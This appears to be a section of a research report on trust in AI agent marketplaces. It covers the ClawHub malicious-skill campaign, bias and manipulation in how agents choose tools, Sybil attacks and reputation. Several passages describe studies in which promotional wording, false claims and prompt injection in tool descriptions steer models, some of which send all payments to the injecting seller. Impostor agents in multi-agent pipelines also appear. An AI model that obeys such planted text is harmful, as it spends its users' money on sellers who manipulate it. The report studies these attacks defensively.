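Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January seven uploaders added 386 more, 354 of them from one account. Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace and disclosed on 1 February that 341 were malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 5 February Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of the packages. This count included packages that ClawHub had already removed. Koi's count reached 824 by 16 February, when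 the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

Most of these skills came with professional-looking instructions that told the user to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which kept antivirus software from scanning its contents. On a Mac, the user had to paste a terminal command that installed a program that steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. Neither report gives the number of victims. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills still online with 14,285 downloads in total, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the attackers inflated download counts.

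Only part of this campaign relied on false names. Koi found 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb". Most of the others had generic names, such as solana-wallet-tracker, and didn't need to impersonate anyone. Requiring signed names would have stopped few of them, since the attackers could have bought a dozen domains for very little. One account had published 677 of the skills, so it was easy to see that they belonged together. A limit on how many skills a new account may upload would probably have stopped more of them.

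ClawHub now scans skills for malicious code, but scanners disagree widely. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five. When the researchers examined a sample of flagged skills together with the projects around them, 15 of 2,887 still looked suspicious. The scanners flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub, but the sample included no ClawHub skills, so it doesn't show how many of those warnings were false.

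OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, also added a button for reporting skills. ClawHub automatically hides any skill that at least three different users report. This lets users hide malicious skills, but it also lets one person with three accounts hide an honest competitor's skill.

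## How agents choose other agents and pass work on

Even if every entry in a registry were genuine, the importer's agent would still have to choose one. A DNS resolver doesn't have to choose, because it looks up an exact name, and the address it receives is either the one the domain's holder published or a false one. The importer's agent looks for "someone who can translate a French supply contract". Several translators may fit, and no signature can show which is best. The candidates also write the descriptions that the agent reads, so a bad translator can win the job without forging anything. DAWN's charter excludes ranking, which leaves it to marketplaces and makers of agent software.

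*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) borrows the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. Claiming a skill costs nothing, so a careful translation agent and a careless one can publish the same description of their skills. Buyers then pay only for average quality, careful translators cut back or leave, and average quality falls. Mittal supports this argument with proofs and a simulation based on invented numbers, which suggest that quality would fall but not how far it would fall in a real market.

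### From search to choice

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, describe how an agent usually picks a tool. Software retrieves a short list of tools whose descriptions resemble the request and puts them in the model's prompt, and the model chooses one. A market may add a step in which the candidates make offers. A candidate has some influence at every step:

| Step | What happens | What a candidate can influence |
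|---|---|---|
| Search | Software finds entries that resemble the request | The words in its description and the number of entries it submits |
| Ranking | Software puts the entries in order | Whatever the ranking counts, such as downloads or ratings |
| Offers | Candidates reply with a price and terms | Its price and how fast it replies |
| Choice | The model reads the entries and offers and picks one | Its claims about itself and its rivals |

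The *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), a proposal from August, would move the search for agents out of the model and into a separate service. Most models now read every available description, which becomes impractical with thousands of agents. A search service could also base its results on who published an entry, whether it meets compliance rules, and how often others use it. These signals are harder to fake than a description, but they can be faked, as the inflated download counts on ClawHub showed.

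### Equal services, unequal shares

Blankenstein and colleagues tested whether models treat equivalent services equally. They formed ten groups of five services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each of seven models handled every request five times, with a different service listed first each time. An unbiased model would have given each service 20% of the requests.

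Bias here means the share of choices that would have to move to make the distribution equal. If a model gives one service 60% of the requests and the other four 10% each, its bias is 40%. The seven models scored between 25% and 38% when their bias toward particular services was averaged with their bias toward positions in the list.

An operator can cancel the preference for a position by shuffling the list. The preference for particular services is harder to remove, and five of the seven models largely favoured the same ones. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a description matched the request, but all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Training a small model further on text about one service raised that service's share from 0.6% to 12.8%.

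The proposed remedy is to have a second model list the services that can do the job and pick one of them at random. The second model almost never included an unsuitable service, though it missed 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice is fair between interchangeable weather services, but translators differ in quality, so it could pick a worse one. It would also give a seller with ten entries ten chances of being picked.

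In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool that differed only in their descriptions. One description had an added sentence that praised the tool and urged models to use it. Across the test, ten models correctly used the edited copy in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. With several edits combined, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B both used the edited copy more than 11 times as often as the original.

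Blankenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that promotional wording had little consistent effect. The two results are compatible because the 50 real services in their study differed in many ways, and few may have carried such blunt instructions, whereas the copies tested by Faghih and colleagues differed only in that wording. Such an instruction probably matters most when a model has little else on which to base its choice.

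### What a sentence is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much one added sentence affects a model's choice between two products. They showed models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added the sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The audit ran 113,472 trials with seven models.

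A claim that a pair of headphones was the best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers, was worth 12.9% of the price to GPT-4o (about $17 on a $130 pair) but only 1.8% to Claude Sonnet. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o and 1.6% to Claude Sonnet. The effect on GPT-4o depended somewhat on relevance, since a recommendation from the same audio experts added only 1.9% to the value of a coffee machine.

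A high figure can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the best-seller claim even when it cost more than twice as much, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%. The audit used only six pairs of products in each category, so the percentages would not apply to translation services. They do show why a seller would add a claim that nobody can check.

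### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, describes a simulated market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent had a request to fill, such as certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with live music. The agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received proposals and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gained the value of the order minus its price, and the value was zero if any requested dish or amenity was missing.

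When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, longer lists led to worse choices. When the list grew from 3 to 100 businesses, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

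The strongest bias was towards the first proposal to arrive. Models accepted it 60–100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 it was only 4.5 times in one setting. In such a market, a translation agent would gain more from a faster server than from a better translation. A marketplace could reduce this advantage by collecting all offers before the buyer sees any. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market with sealed bids, where the hiring agent compares price, reputation and proposed approach.

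Bansal and colleagues also let businesses manipulate their descriptions with false claims of awards and popularity, warnings about rivals, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that used prompt injection.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that newer models may resist these manipulations better, but they were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can adapt. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjusted a hostile tool against one model until that model used it in 93.6% of runs. Four other models then used the same tool, with no further changes, in 63.6% of runs.

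Manipulation still seems rare on published agent cards. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read every card and judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. Sellers currently have little to gain from such tricks because they have so few agents to compete against.

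### When A hires B and B hires C

Suppose the importer's agent (A) hires translate.example (B), which passes the contract to a cheaper translator (C). As on a BGP path, each party deals directly only with its neighbours and relies on them for information about anyone further away. If one party accepts a false statement, it may pass it on.

However, a BGP announcement at least lists the networks it has supposedly crossed, while an A2A task doesn't show A which agents handle the work after B. Encryption can also hide the contents of packets from the networks along a route, because those networks only have to forward the packets. But B has to read the contract to translate it or divide it up, and it can change the translation before returning it.

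Mistakes also accumulate along a chain of agents. If three agents each do their part correctly 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, Mittal calculates that the final result is correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If checks between agents catch half the mistakes at each step, the chance of an undetected mistake falls from 15% to 7.5% per step, and about 79% of jobs finish without one. Agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, so a chain of them may do better than 61%, but they will also catch fewer of each other's mistakes.

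#### The ends and the steps between

A can identify B from its certificate. If C signed its translation and B passed on the signature, A could also identify C and check that nobody had altered the text. A would then know the first and last agents in the chain, much as a network can identify its neighbour and check a route's origin. A still wouldn't know what B had asked C to do, or whether another agent had read the contract in between.

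To prove each step, every agent would have to sign the task when passing it on and name the next recipient, as BGPsec requires of networks. Valid signatures still wouldn't show that B was allowed to share the contract. To check that, A would need a rule such as a published list of B's subcontractors, similar to the provider lists in ASPA. B has a commercial reason not to publish one, because an importer who knows about C can hire it directly.

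#### Authority and data

B can pass on authority, data or both. Authority is permission to act for the importer, for example to spend up to $200 on a specialist. The importer can sign a statement that sets a limit, a purpose and an expiry date, and can cancel it later. Anyone who receives a payment request can check the statement and refuse a request that doesn't meet its terms.

Because the contract is data, the importer can't take back C's copy by cancelling a permission. Signed spending limits don't restrict what C does with the text either. The importer can only limit what it sends, for instance by removing names and prices, or require B by contract not to share it.

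A's model may also treat data as instructions. If the translation contains a sentence that reads like a command, the model may follow it and spend money that nobody authorised. Routers don't have this weakness because they forward ordinary traffic without treating its contents as routing instructions.

### Identity by position

A framework is the software that connects several agents into one workflow. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that current frameworks identify an agent by its place in the workflow instead of by a key or other credential. For example, when a framework retries a failed research step, it accepts whatever process answers in the research agent's place.

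The researchers examined records of 147 runs from two benchmarks and found this weakness in 77. Nobody had attacked these runs, so the records show only an opportunity for impersonation. The researchers then built a workflow with ten agents and replaced some of them with impostors. The attack succeeded in 76–78% of runs whether the agents used GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. These similar rates support their view that the design of the workflow matters more than the model. The paper's comparison of the attacks is less reliable, because it describes prompt injection as the most effective but reports the lowest success rates for it.

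Within one company, identifying an agent by its position may be adequate, because the company controls which program fills each position. It is inadequate when the researcher agent belongs to another operator. A similar assumption let an impostor use another company's AS number in July 2025. A framework could require each outside agent to prove that it holds a known key, and repeat the check after every retry. This would keep out impostors, but not a genuine agent that returns bad work.

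### Remedies and their costs

#### Attested abilities

An independent tester can examine an agent and sign a statement of the results. Mittal proposes that testers publish the test and a full transcript so others can repeat the test. Testers would also enter the statement in a public log. The statement would expire after a set time or when the operator changes the model.

In Mittal's model, a false claim stops being worthwhile when the cost of keeping it up, *c*, exceeds the gain from it, *g*. If a translator could earn an extra $2,000 by falsely claiming legal expertise before buyers noticed, the claim would stop being worthwhile only if faking its way through the tests and dealing with the consequences cost it more than that.

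Testing is expensive and has to be repeated after each change of model. Many buyers can share one result, which lowers the cost for each of them. But a tester may take bribes or choose easy questions, and an operator may switch models without telling anyone. Publishing the questions lets outsiders repeat the test, but it also lets operators prepare for it.

#### Trial tasks

The importer can test a translator itself by sending clauses for which it already has correct translations. This requires no trust in an outside tester, but a small sample doesn't separate good agents from mediocre ones very well. Suppose a good translator gets 95% of clauses right and a mediocre one 85%, and the importer accepts anyone who passes the following test:

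| Test | Good translator passes | Mediocre translator passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clauses, at most 2 mistakes | 92% | 40% |
| 100 clauses, at most 10 mistakes | 99% | 10% |

The importer would have to pay each candidate for 100 translations and a qualified person to prepare the answers. That makes sense for a company with thousands of contracts a year, but not for one with five. The translator may also recognise the test and use a better model for it than for ordinary work.

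#### Signed delegation

Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, uses signed statements of authority called mandates. According to Bansal and colleagues, more than 60 organisations helped to develop it, including Mastercard and PayPal. A mandate can prove what the importer authorised, which helps in a payment dispute, but it doesn't show how good the translation is.

Operators have to protect their signing keys, and sellers and payment companies have to check the mandates. The importer also has to set spending limits beforehand. Lowering a limit reduces how much money a dishonest agent can take, but it can also stop an honest job halfway through.

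#### Curated lists

An organization can examine agents in advance and let buyers choose only from a list of those it approves. Browsers' lists of certificate authorities work this way. The list's owner has to pay for the examinations, new agents have to wait for approval, and the owner gains power over who gets work.

Software can do part of the screening. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues asked nine models to judge the 310 published cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had judged suspicious or malicious, but also flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 and flagged about 129 harmless cards. Someone has to review each false alarm, or an honest agent will be excluded. The models judged only the text on the cards, so a well-written card for an incompetent translator would pass.

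Approval also gives no protection if an attacker takes over an approved company's domain and replaces its card. The list's owner can reduce this risk by storing a hash of each approved card and reviewing any card that changes, but this makes the list more work to maintain.

A short list may itself help the importer. The models in Magentic Marketplace generally chose better from 3 businesses than from 100, and a company that needs a few contracts translated each year loses little by choosing among ten vetted translators. Short lists are harder to justify for rare skills, because the only suitable agent may be one that no list's owner has examined.

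## One party, many identities: the Sybil attack

A list of ten vetted translators gives the importer less choice than it seems to if one company runs six of them. Similarly, if the importer asks three agents to translate a clause and accepts the version that at least two agree on, an operator who runs two of the three decides the result. Certificates don't reveal that one operator runs several agents, because each agent can have its own genuine name and key.

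*The Sybil Attack*, published in 2002 by the Microsoft researcher Douceur, is the standard analysis. It examines peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store files or do work for each other. Such a system keeps copies of a file on several computers so that no single dishonest participant can destroy it. If one participant holds all the copies under different names, the copies protect the file no better than a single copy would.

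### Douceur's argument

Douceur separates a party from its identity, which is a lasting name such as a public key. A computer on the network sees only identities. To find out whether two of them belong to different parties, it can ask an authority it trusts, test them itself, or rely on other participants. Without an authority, the argument runs as follows:

1. Two identities can prove that they are different parties only by doing something together that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute.
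2. Parties have unequal resources, and the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. A party with *r* times that participant's resources can pass *r* tests at once and so appear as about *r* parties.
3. Computing power is reusable. If the tests take place at different times, a party can pass one, then pass the next under a new name with the same machine, and continue without limit.
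4. Suppose participants also accept any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. A party that has obtained *q* identities can then vouch for as many more as it likes.
5. Honest participants must also test at the same time as each other. If 1,000 of them don't, and 50 vouchers are enough, someone with minimal resources can show a different name to each group of 50 in turn and end up with 20 accepted identities.

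In a typical puzzle, the tester sends a random number *y*, and the newcomer has to find *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* joined together ends in *n* zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but the tester can check an answer by computing one hash. If the puzzle takes a phone one minute, a server a thousand times as fast can solve a thousand puzzles in that minute and pass as a thousand phones.

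Extra identities also weaken any system that needs most participants to be honest. If each dishonest party can have 20 identities, a system that tolerates one dishonest identity in three can tolerate only about one dishonest party in 60.

Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if participants have nearly equal resources, all test each other at the same time, and require more vouchers than there are dishonest parties. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

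### How far the premises hold

Most systems have some authority. Douceur noted that a system that identifies computers by their IP addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses. Agents rely on registrars and on GitHub in the same way, but a registrar will sell one customer a hundred domains. An authority helps only if it limits how many identities each party can have, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* objects that Douceur offers no way to do this. In practice someone has to check people by hand or in person, which is expensive, and the authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

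Anyone can rent a thousand servers for an hour, so a system can't safely assume that its participants have equal resources. The cryptocurrency Bitcoin avoids the problem by basing influence on computing power instead of counting identities. Splitting a machine among a thousand names therefore gives its owner no extra influence. This approach doesn't help when a system is meant to give every firm one vote.

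Douceur describes an exception to the third premise. A tester can give each identity a large, unique file and repeatedly ask for random excerpts, so a party with many identities must keep storing a file for each one. But this also requires honest participants to fill most of their disks with test data.

The fourth premise treats all vouchers alike, but it can matter a great deal who trusts them, and systems based on social ties use that information. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues also set a more modest goal than Douceur's. They argue that honest users can work together safely if there are few enough false identities relative to honest ones.

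### File sharing and Tor

Yu and colleagues cite Sybil attacks observed in the file-sharing system Maze, and an experiment in which such attacks were surprisingly easy to launch on the much larger eMule network. Computers on eMule chose their own identifiers, so an attacker could create new identities freely.

The Tor network hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through a series of relays, most of which volunteers run. A party that controls the first and last relay on a user's route can match the traffic at both ends and identify the user. In July 2014 the Tor Project reported that attackers had been using a group of about 115 relays to try to expose users since 30 January. The group made up about 6.4% of the capacity for first relays. The project's monitoring software had flagged the relays when they joined, but its staff had decided that they were too small a share of the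 network to matter. Tor sends more traffic to faster relays, so the attackers had to pay for real bandwidth, but the expense apparently didn't deter them.

### LayerZero's offer to cheats

Some cryptocurrency projects give free tokens to people who have used their service. These giveaways, called airdrops, reward anyone who can pass for many different users. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) describes one operator who used more than 20,000 accounts and a fake exchange to qualify for tokens from the ZKsync network.

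In May 2024, LayerZero, which connects different blockchains, asked people to report their own Sybil addresses. Those who did so within 14 days would get 15% of their planned tokens, and anyone it caught later would get nothing. After the deadline, LayerZero would publish a list of suspects and pay informants 10% of the tokens meant for each address they exposed.

Suppose an address would receive *A* tokens and its owner expects LayerZero to detect it with probability *d*. The owner gets 0.15*A* by confessing and an average of (1 − *d*)*A* by staying silent, so confessing is better only if *d* is above 85%.

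Four days before the deadline, LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, said users had confessed to up to 100,000 addresses, according to ForkLog (2024). Qureshi's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* reports that the company then published 800,000 suspected addresses, 13% of the six million that had used its service. The Defiant later reported that 1.28 million wallets were eligible for tokens and that Pellegrino considered roughly a million of the six million to be Sybils.

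About one in ten of those had confessed by the time of Pellegrino's count. Most of the other owners presumably thought they had more than a 15% chance of escaping detection, unless they hadn't heard of the offer. The total of a million comes from the company's own detection methods, so it leaves out everyone they missed and may include some honest users.

### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days it had 1.5 million registered agents, and Fortune (2026) put the total above 1.6 million by early February. The security company Wiz found that a configuration error had exposed the site's database. It listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and people could pose as agents and post.

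Reid and colleagues cite the gap between the number of agents and the number of owners as some evidence of fabricated identities. But the average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had hundreds of thousands, and having 88 agents is not in itself deceptive.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the behaviour of 27,269 agents over nine days. They found signs of coordination in 3,734 of them, or 13.7%. The signs were similar names, activity at the same times, and duplicate posts. One operation used 136 names to post the same text 2,411 times. The text was meant to create units of a cryptocurrency. Another group used 141 numbered versions of one name.

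This evidence varies in strength. The 136 names with identical posts very probably had one operator. But two agents that are active at the same times may only have owners in the same time zone, and an operator who numbers its agents is making little effort to hide that they belong together. The true share of Sybils could therefore be lower than 13.7%. It could also be higher, because an operator who varied the names, times and wording could escape detection.

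The site's votes were unreliable. The highest-scoring post had 730,718 upvotes, about 43 for every owner. Extra agents may not explain all of them, because one agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. An agent that used these scores to decide what to read or believe would have been easy to mislead. Agent registries have Sybils too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged 59% to 91% of their reviewers as Sybils, depending on the blockchain.

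### Computing power, deposits and fees

A defence against Sybil attacks has to tie each identity to something an attacker can't copy for free. The options differ in how much it costs to keep many identities for a long time. This table uses invented prices to compare them for an attacker who wants 1,000 identities for two years.

| Requirement for each identity | Cost in the first year | Cost in the second year |
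|---|---|---|
| An account at least a week old | Nothing | Nothing |
| A one-hour puzzle at registration, on a server that costs $0.10 an hour | $100 | Nothing |
| A $100 deposit, returned after a week | About $96 in lost interest at 5% | Nothing |
| A $100 deposit, returned when the identity ends | $5,000 in lost interest | $5,000 |
| A fee of $1 a month | $12,000 | $12,000 |

ClawHub had the first requirement, which slows down an attacker who needs an account today, but an attacker can wait out the week with a thousand accounts as easily as with one. Under the third requirement, someone with only $100 can reuse the same deposit for a new identity every week, much as Douceur described reusing computing power.

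In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) define *C*(*s*, *T*) as the least an attacker must spend to keep the influence of *s* participants for *T* periods. They prove that *C* grows more slowly than *s* × *T* if influence adds up and the attacker can divide the resource, reuse it and move it between identities. This is because the attacker can buy the resource once and keep using it. The cost grows at least in proportion to *s* × *T* only if each identity needs a fresh supply in every period and nobody can store or transfer that supply.

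Maleki and colleagues count staked money, which participants lock up to gain influence, as reusable. The attacker eventually gets the deposit back, although without the interest it would have earned while locked up, as in the fourth row.

Reusable resources also tend to end up under the control of a few organisations. Bitcoin miners combine their computing power in pools, and the four largest pools have routinely controlled more than half of the network's total. In 2023 one company, Lido, controlled about 30% of the money staked on Ethereum. Outsiders see thousands of participants in such systems, but a few organisations coordinate most of them.

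For agents, a recurring fee is the strongest of these barriers, but it has to exceed what an identity is worth to the attacker. ClawHub hides a skill after three users report it, so at $1 per account an attacker could hide a competitor's skill for $3. A fee high enough to prevent this would discourage honest users from reporting anything. Even at $1 a month per agent, a company with 5,000 legitimate agents would pay $60,000 a year. Charging for each vote, or for use above a free allowance, would burden such a company less.

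### One credential per person

A personhood credential shows that its holder is human without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (2024) requires an issuer, such as a government, to give each person at most one credential. It also requires that the holder have one fixed pseudonym at each service, different from those used elsewhere. A forum can therefore limit each person to one account and keep out someone it has banned. Neither the forum nor the issuer can track the person on other sites, even if they cooperate.

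These credentials rely on the fact that AI systems can't pass as human offline, for example at an office that checks documents, and can't break modern cryptography. The usual online tests are weaker because AI can solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

Each issuer applies the limit separately, so a person recognised by three issuers could hold three credentials. People can also sell or lend their credentials. Maleki and colleagues warn that the cost of holding many identities stays high only if nobody can resell credentials, share them or let software use them. The last condition is a problem for AI agents, which are software meant to act for their owners.

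The method can't show that two agents are distinct. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that agents have no bodies to check and that an operator can copy them for almost nothing. It treats a Sybil-resistant identity for agents as an open problem. A service could instead count the people behind the agents. If the importer's thousand agents all presented one pseudonym, the service would know they had one owner and could give them one vote in total.

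### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit represent participants as points in a network and connect two points when the people behind them trust each other in real life. An attacker can create any number of identities and link them to one another, but can link one to an honest user only by winning that person's trust. These links to honest users, called attack edges, are the only connections between the false identities and everyone else, no matter how many identities the attacker creates.

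In SybilGuard, each participant fixes a rule that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. A route follows these rules from participant to participant for a set number of steps. Once two routes take the same link in the same direction, they stay together. A participant accepts a newcomer only if their routes cross and the participant at the crossing has registered the newcomer's public key.

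The routes of false identities must cross an attack edge to reach honest participants, and routes that cross the same edge merge. After that, they differ only in how many steps they have left. Each such route can register only one key, so the number of false identities per attack edge can't exceed the length of a route, which is proportional to √*n* × log *n* for *n* honest participants. SybilLimit reduces the bound per attack edge to a multiple of log *n*.

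| With a million honest participants | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False identities accepted per attack edge | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges needed to match the number of honest participants | About 500 | About 100,000 |
| Attack edges above which the bound fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |

Both systems assume that the social network is fast mixing, meaning that after a number of steps proportional to log *n*, the position of someone following random links barely depends on where they started. A network of tight groups with few links between them mixes slowly.

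Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on three real networks and concluded that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured mixing directly in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010). A walk needed 100 to 400 steps to come reasonably close to the final distribution on data from Facebook, YouTube and a database of computer science papers, and 1,500 to 2,500 on data from the blogging site LiveJournal. These figures are for the worst starting points. Walks from most other points needed fewer steps, but still more than the 10 or 15 that SybilLimit used. Mohaisen and colleagues also objected that the earlier tests had removed participants with few links and had not measured how many honest users the system rejected.

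Longer walks weaken the protection. With *g* attack edges and *n* participants, the chance that a walk of *l* steps from a random honest participant enters the attacker's part of the network is at most *g* × *l*/*n*. For 1,000 attack edges and a million participants, this limit is 1.5% for 15 steps and 40% for 400.

These systems also need both links that are hard to fake and networks that mix quickly, and the two tend to conflict. *Keep your friends close* reports that networks of people who really know each other, such as co-authors, mix more slowly than networks of casual online contacts. An honest user in a small, close group can look much like a Sybil.

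Agents have no friendships, but a registry could link operators that have done business together. An attacker could then buy an attack edge with one small genuine order. If an order costs $20 and each attack edge admits ten false identities, each false identity costs $2. Agents that accept small orders automatically would make attack edges easy to collect.

### When one operator runs thousands

In Douceur's model an honest party presents exactly one identity, but honest operators of agents don't limit themselves to one. A translation company might run a separate agent for each client so that clients' documents never mix, or start 5,000 agents for a large job and delete them an hour later. A system that treated every group of agents with a single operator as an attack would shut out some of its best customers.

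Having many identities does harm when a decision depends on the number of separate parties. If a registry lets its members vote on a rule, the translation company should have one vote, however many agents it has. Likewise, when the importer collects three bids to compare prices, they should come from three different sellers, because a single seller behind all three can set them as it likes. Reid and colleagues warn that such a seller could also appear to competition authorities as several independent firms.

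It is less clear whether quotas should apply to each agent or each operator. If a service offers ten free pages of translation, it should limit them to ten per operator, or one person could use many agents to translate a whole book for free. But a fixed limit per operator on paid work would give a company with 5,000 busy agents the same allowance as a person with one. If the service sells capacity by the page, it doesn't need to count agents or operators for paid work.

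Counting operators doesn't guarantee independent judgement either, since agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Tying agents to a person or company

To count operators, a service needs to know which agents share one. If every agent had an identifiable party behind it, as Reid and colleagues want, others could recognise when the same party is behind many agents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) requires a check of the legal entity behind each agent, which makes new identities more expensive and gives victims someone to hold responsible.

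*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines a link to a responsible human with fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour. The fingerprints may reveal that an operator has secretly switched models. But thousands of unrelated operators can use one model and a single operator can use several, so the fingerprints are poor evidence of how many operators there are, and the link to a human is needed to establish that.

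A company registration is weaker evidence of a separate party than a personhood credential, because one person can own many companies. If forming a company costs $100 and each company gets one vote, one person can buy five votes for $500. To prevent this, a service would have to check who owns each company, and owners can hide behind relatives or foreign firms.

A public link between agents and their owners also reduces privacy. A supplier that recognised all the importer's agents could see how urgently the importer was looking for oak and raise its price. Using a different pseudonym with each service would prevent suppliers from pooling what they know about the importer, but the importer couldn't use a translator's pseudonym to identify whom to sue. The credential shows that the raters, voters or bidders are distinct people, but not who is responsible for them. An issuer could keep the names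 and disclose them to a court, but it would then be able to trace people, which the scheme in *Personhood credentials* is designed to prevent.

Some honest operators would be shut out because they lack the documents that issuers accept or live where no issuer operates. Reid and colleagues add that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, while people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. No organisation yet does for agents what Let's Encrypt did for websites. A registry could still admit agents without a verified owner but exclude them from votes and free allowances.

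### Hijacked agents

An attacker who takes over real agents doesn't need false identities. The database error at Moltbook exposed the access tokens of all 1.5 million agents, and Wiz found that anyone could have used them to take over every account. An attacker who did so would have controlled the agents of about 17,000 real people. Checking that every agent had a verified human owner would not have detected the attack, and a rule of one vote per owner would have given the attacker about 17,000 votes.

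SybilLimit counts a hijacked participant as a Sybil, so each of its existing links to an honest partner becomes an attack edge. Hijacking one agent with 50 honest partners could let in about 500 more false identities, at ten per edge.

The attacker may be able to influence many operators' agents without any passwords, by putting a prompt injection in a tool or web page that they all use. Controlling a few agents can be enough. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and Du in which a controlled minority of agents used confident arguments to steer a debate towards the attacker's answer.

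Once an operator notices a hijacking, it can revoke the agent's credentials, but other parties must learn of the revocation. Decentralised schemes usually rely on credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months. Monitoring software can also look for agents that suddenly start to act alike, but it will sometimes be wrong. A port closure, for example, could make hundreds of honest purchasing agents search for a new carrier within the same minute.

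## Reputation when new identities are cheap

Even if the importer knew that the 312 ratings came from 312 separate firms, it would still have to decide what they predict. A reputation is a forecast of how a party will behave, based on its past behavior. An identity shows only that today's translate.example is the same party as last month's. A certification is an outsider's statement that the translator met some standard on the day of the test. Reputation can cover conduct that no test covers, such as whether the translator refunds a botched job, but only if the translator keeps the same name long enough to build a record.

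A record can show skill, because a translator that got 300 contracts right will probably get the next one right. It can also deter cheating, but only if an established seller is better off than a new one. Otherwise a cheat loses nothing by dropping its name and returning under another, a practice known as whitewashing.

### What a fresh start is worth

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; final version 2001) models a large community whose members can change names freely. In each round, members meet in random pairs. If both are honest, each gains 1. A cheat gains 2 from an honest partner, who loses 1, and two cheats gain nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a name without a history may belong to a real newcomer or to a cheat who has just changed names.

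Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round and are replaced by newcomers. A member gets 1 from a round of honest play with an honest partner, and 2 from cheating that partner. If names are permanent, the community can punish a cheat by cheating it in the next round, which gives it −1 instead of 1. The cheat has a 90% chance of still being there, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, more than the 1 it gained by cheating. If names are free and members welcome newcomers, the cheat can change its name after each round, escape punishment and get 2 every time.

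The community can prevent this by making newcomers pay dues. Established members cheat newcomers in a share *q* of their meetings, and newcomers have to put up with it. A cheat who returns under a new name then loses 2 each time an established member cheats it, and established members are 90% of its possible partners. It also gives up its own right to cheat newcomers, the other 10%, for an extra 1. Cheating stops paying when

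0.9 × (0.9 × 2*q* + 0.1 × *q*) ≥ 1

which requires *q* to be at least 58.5%. The average gain per round falls from 1 to about 0.95, and honest newcomers bear the cost.

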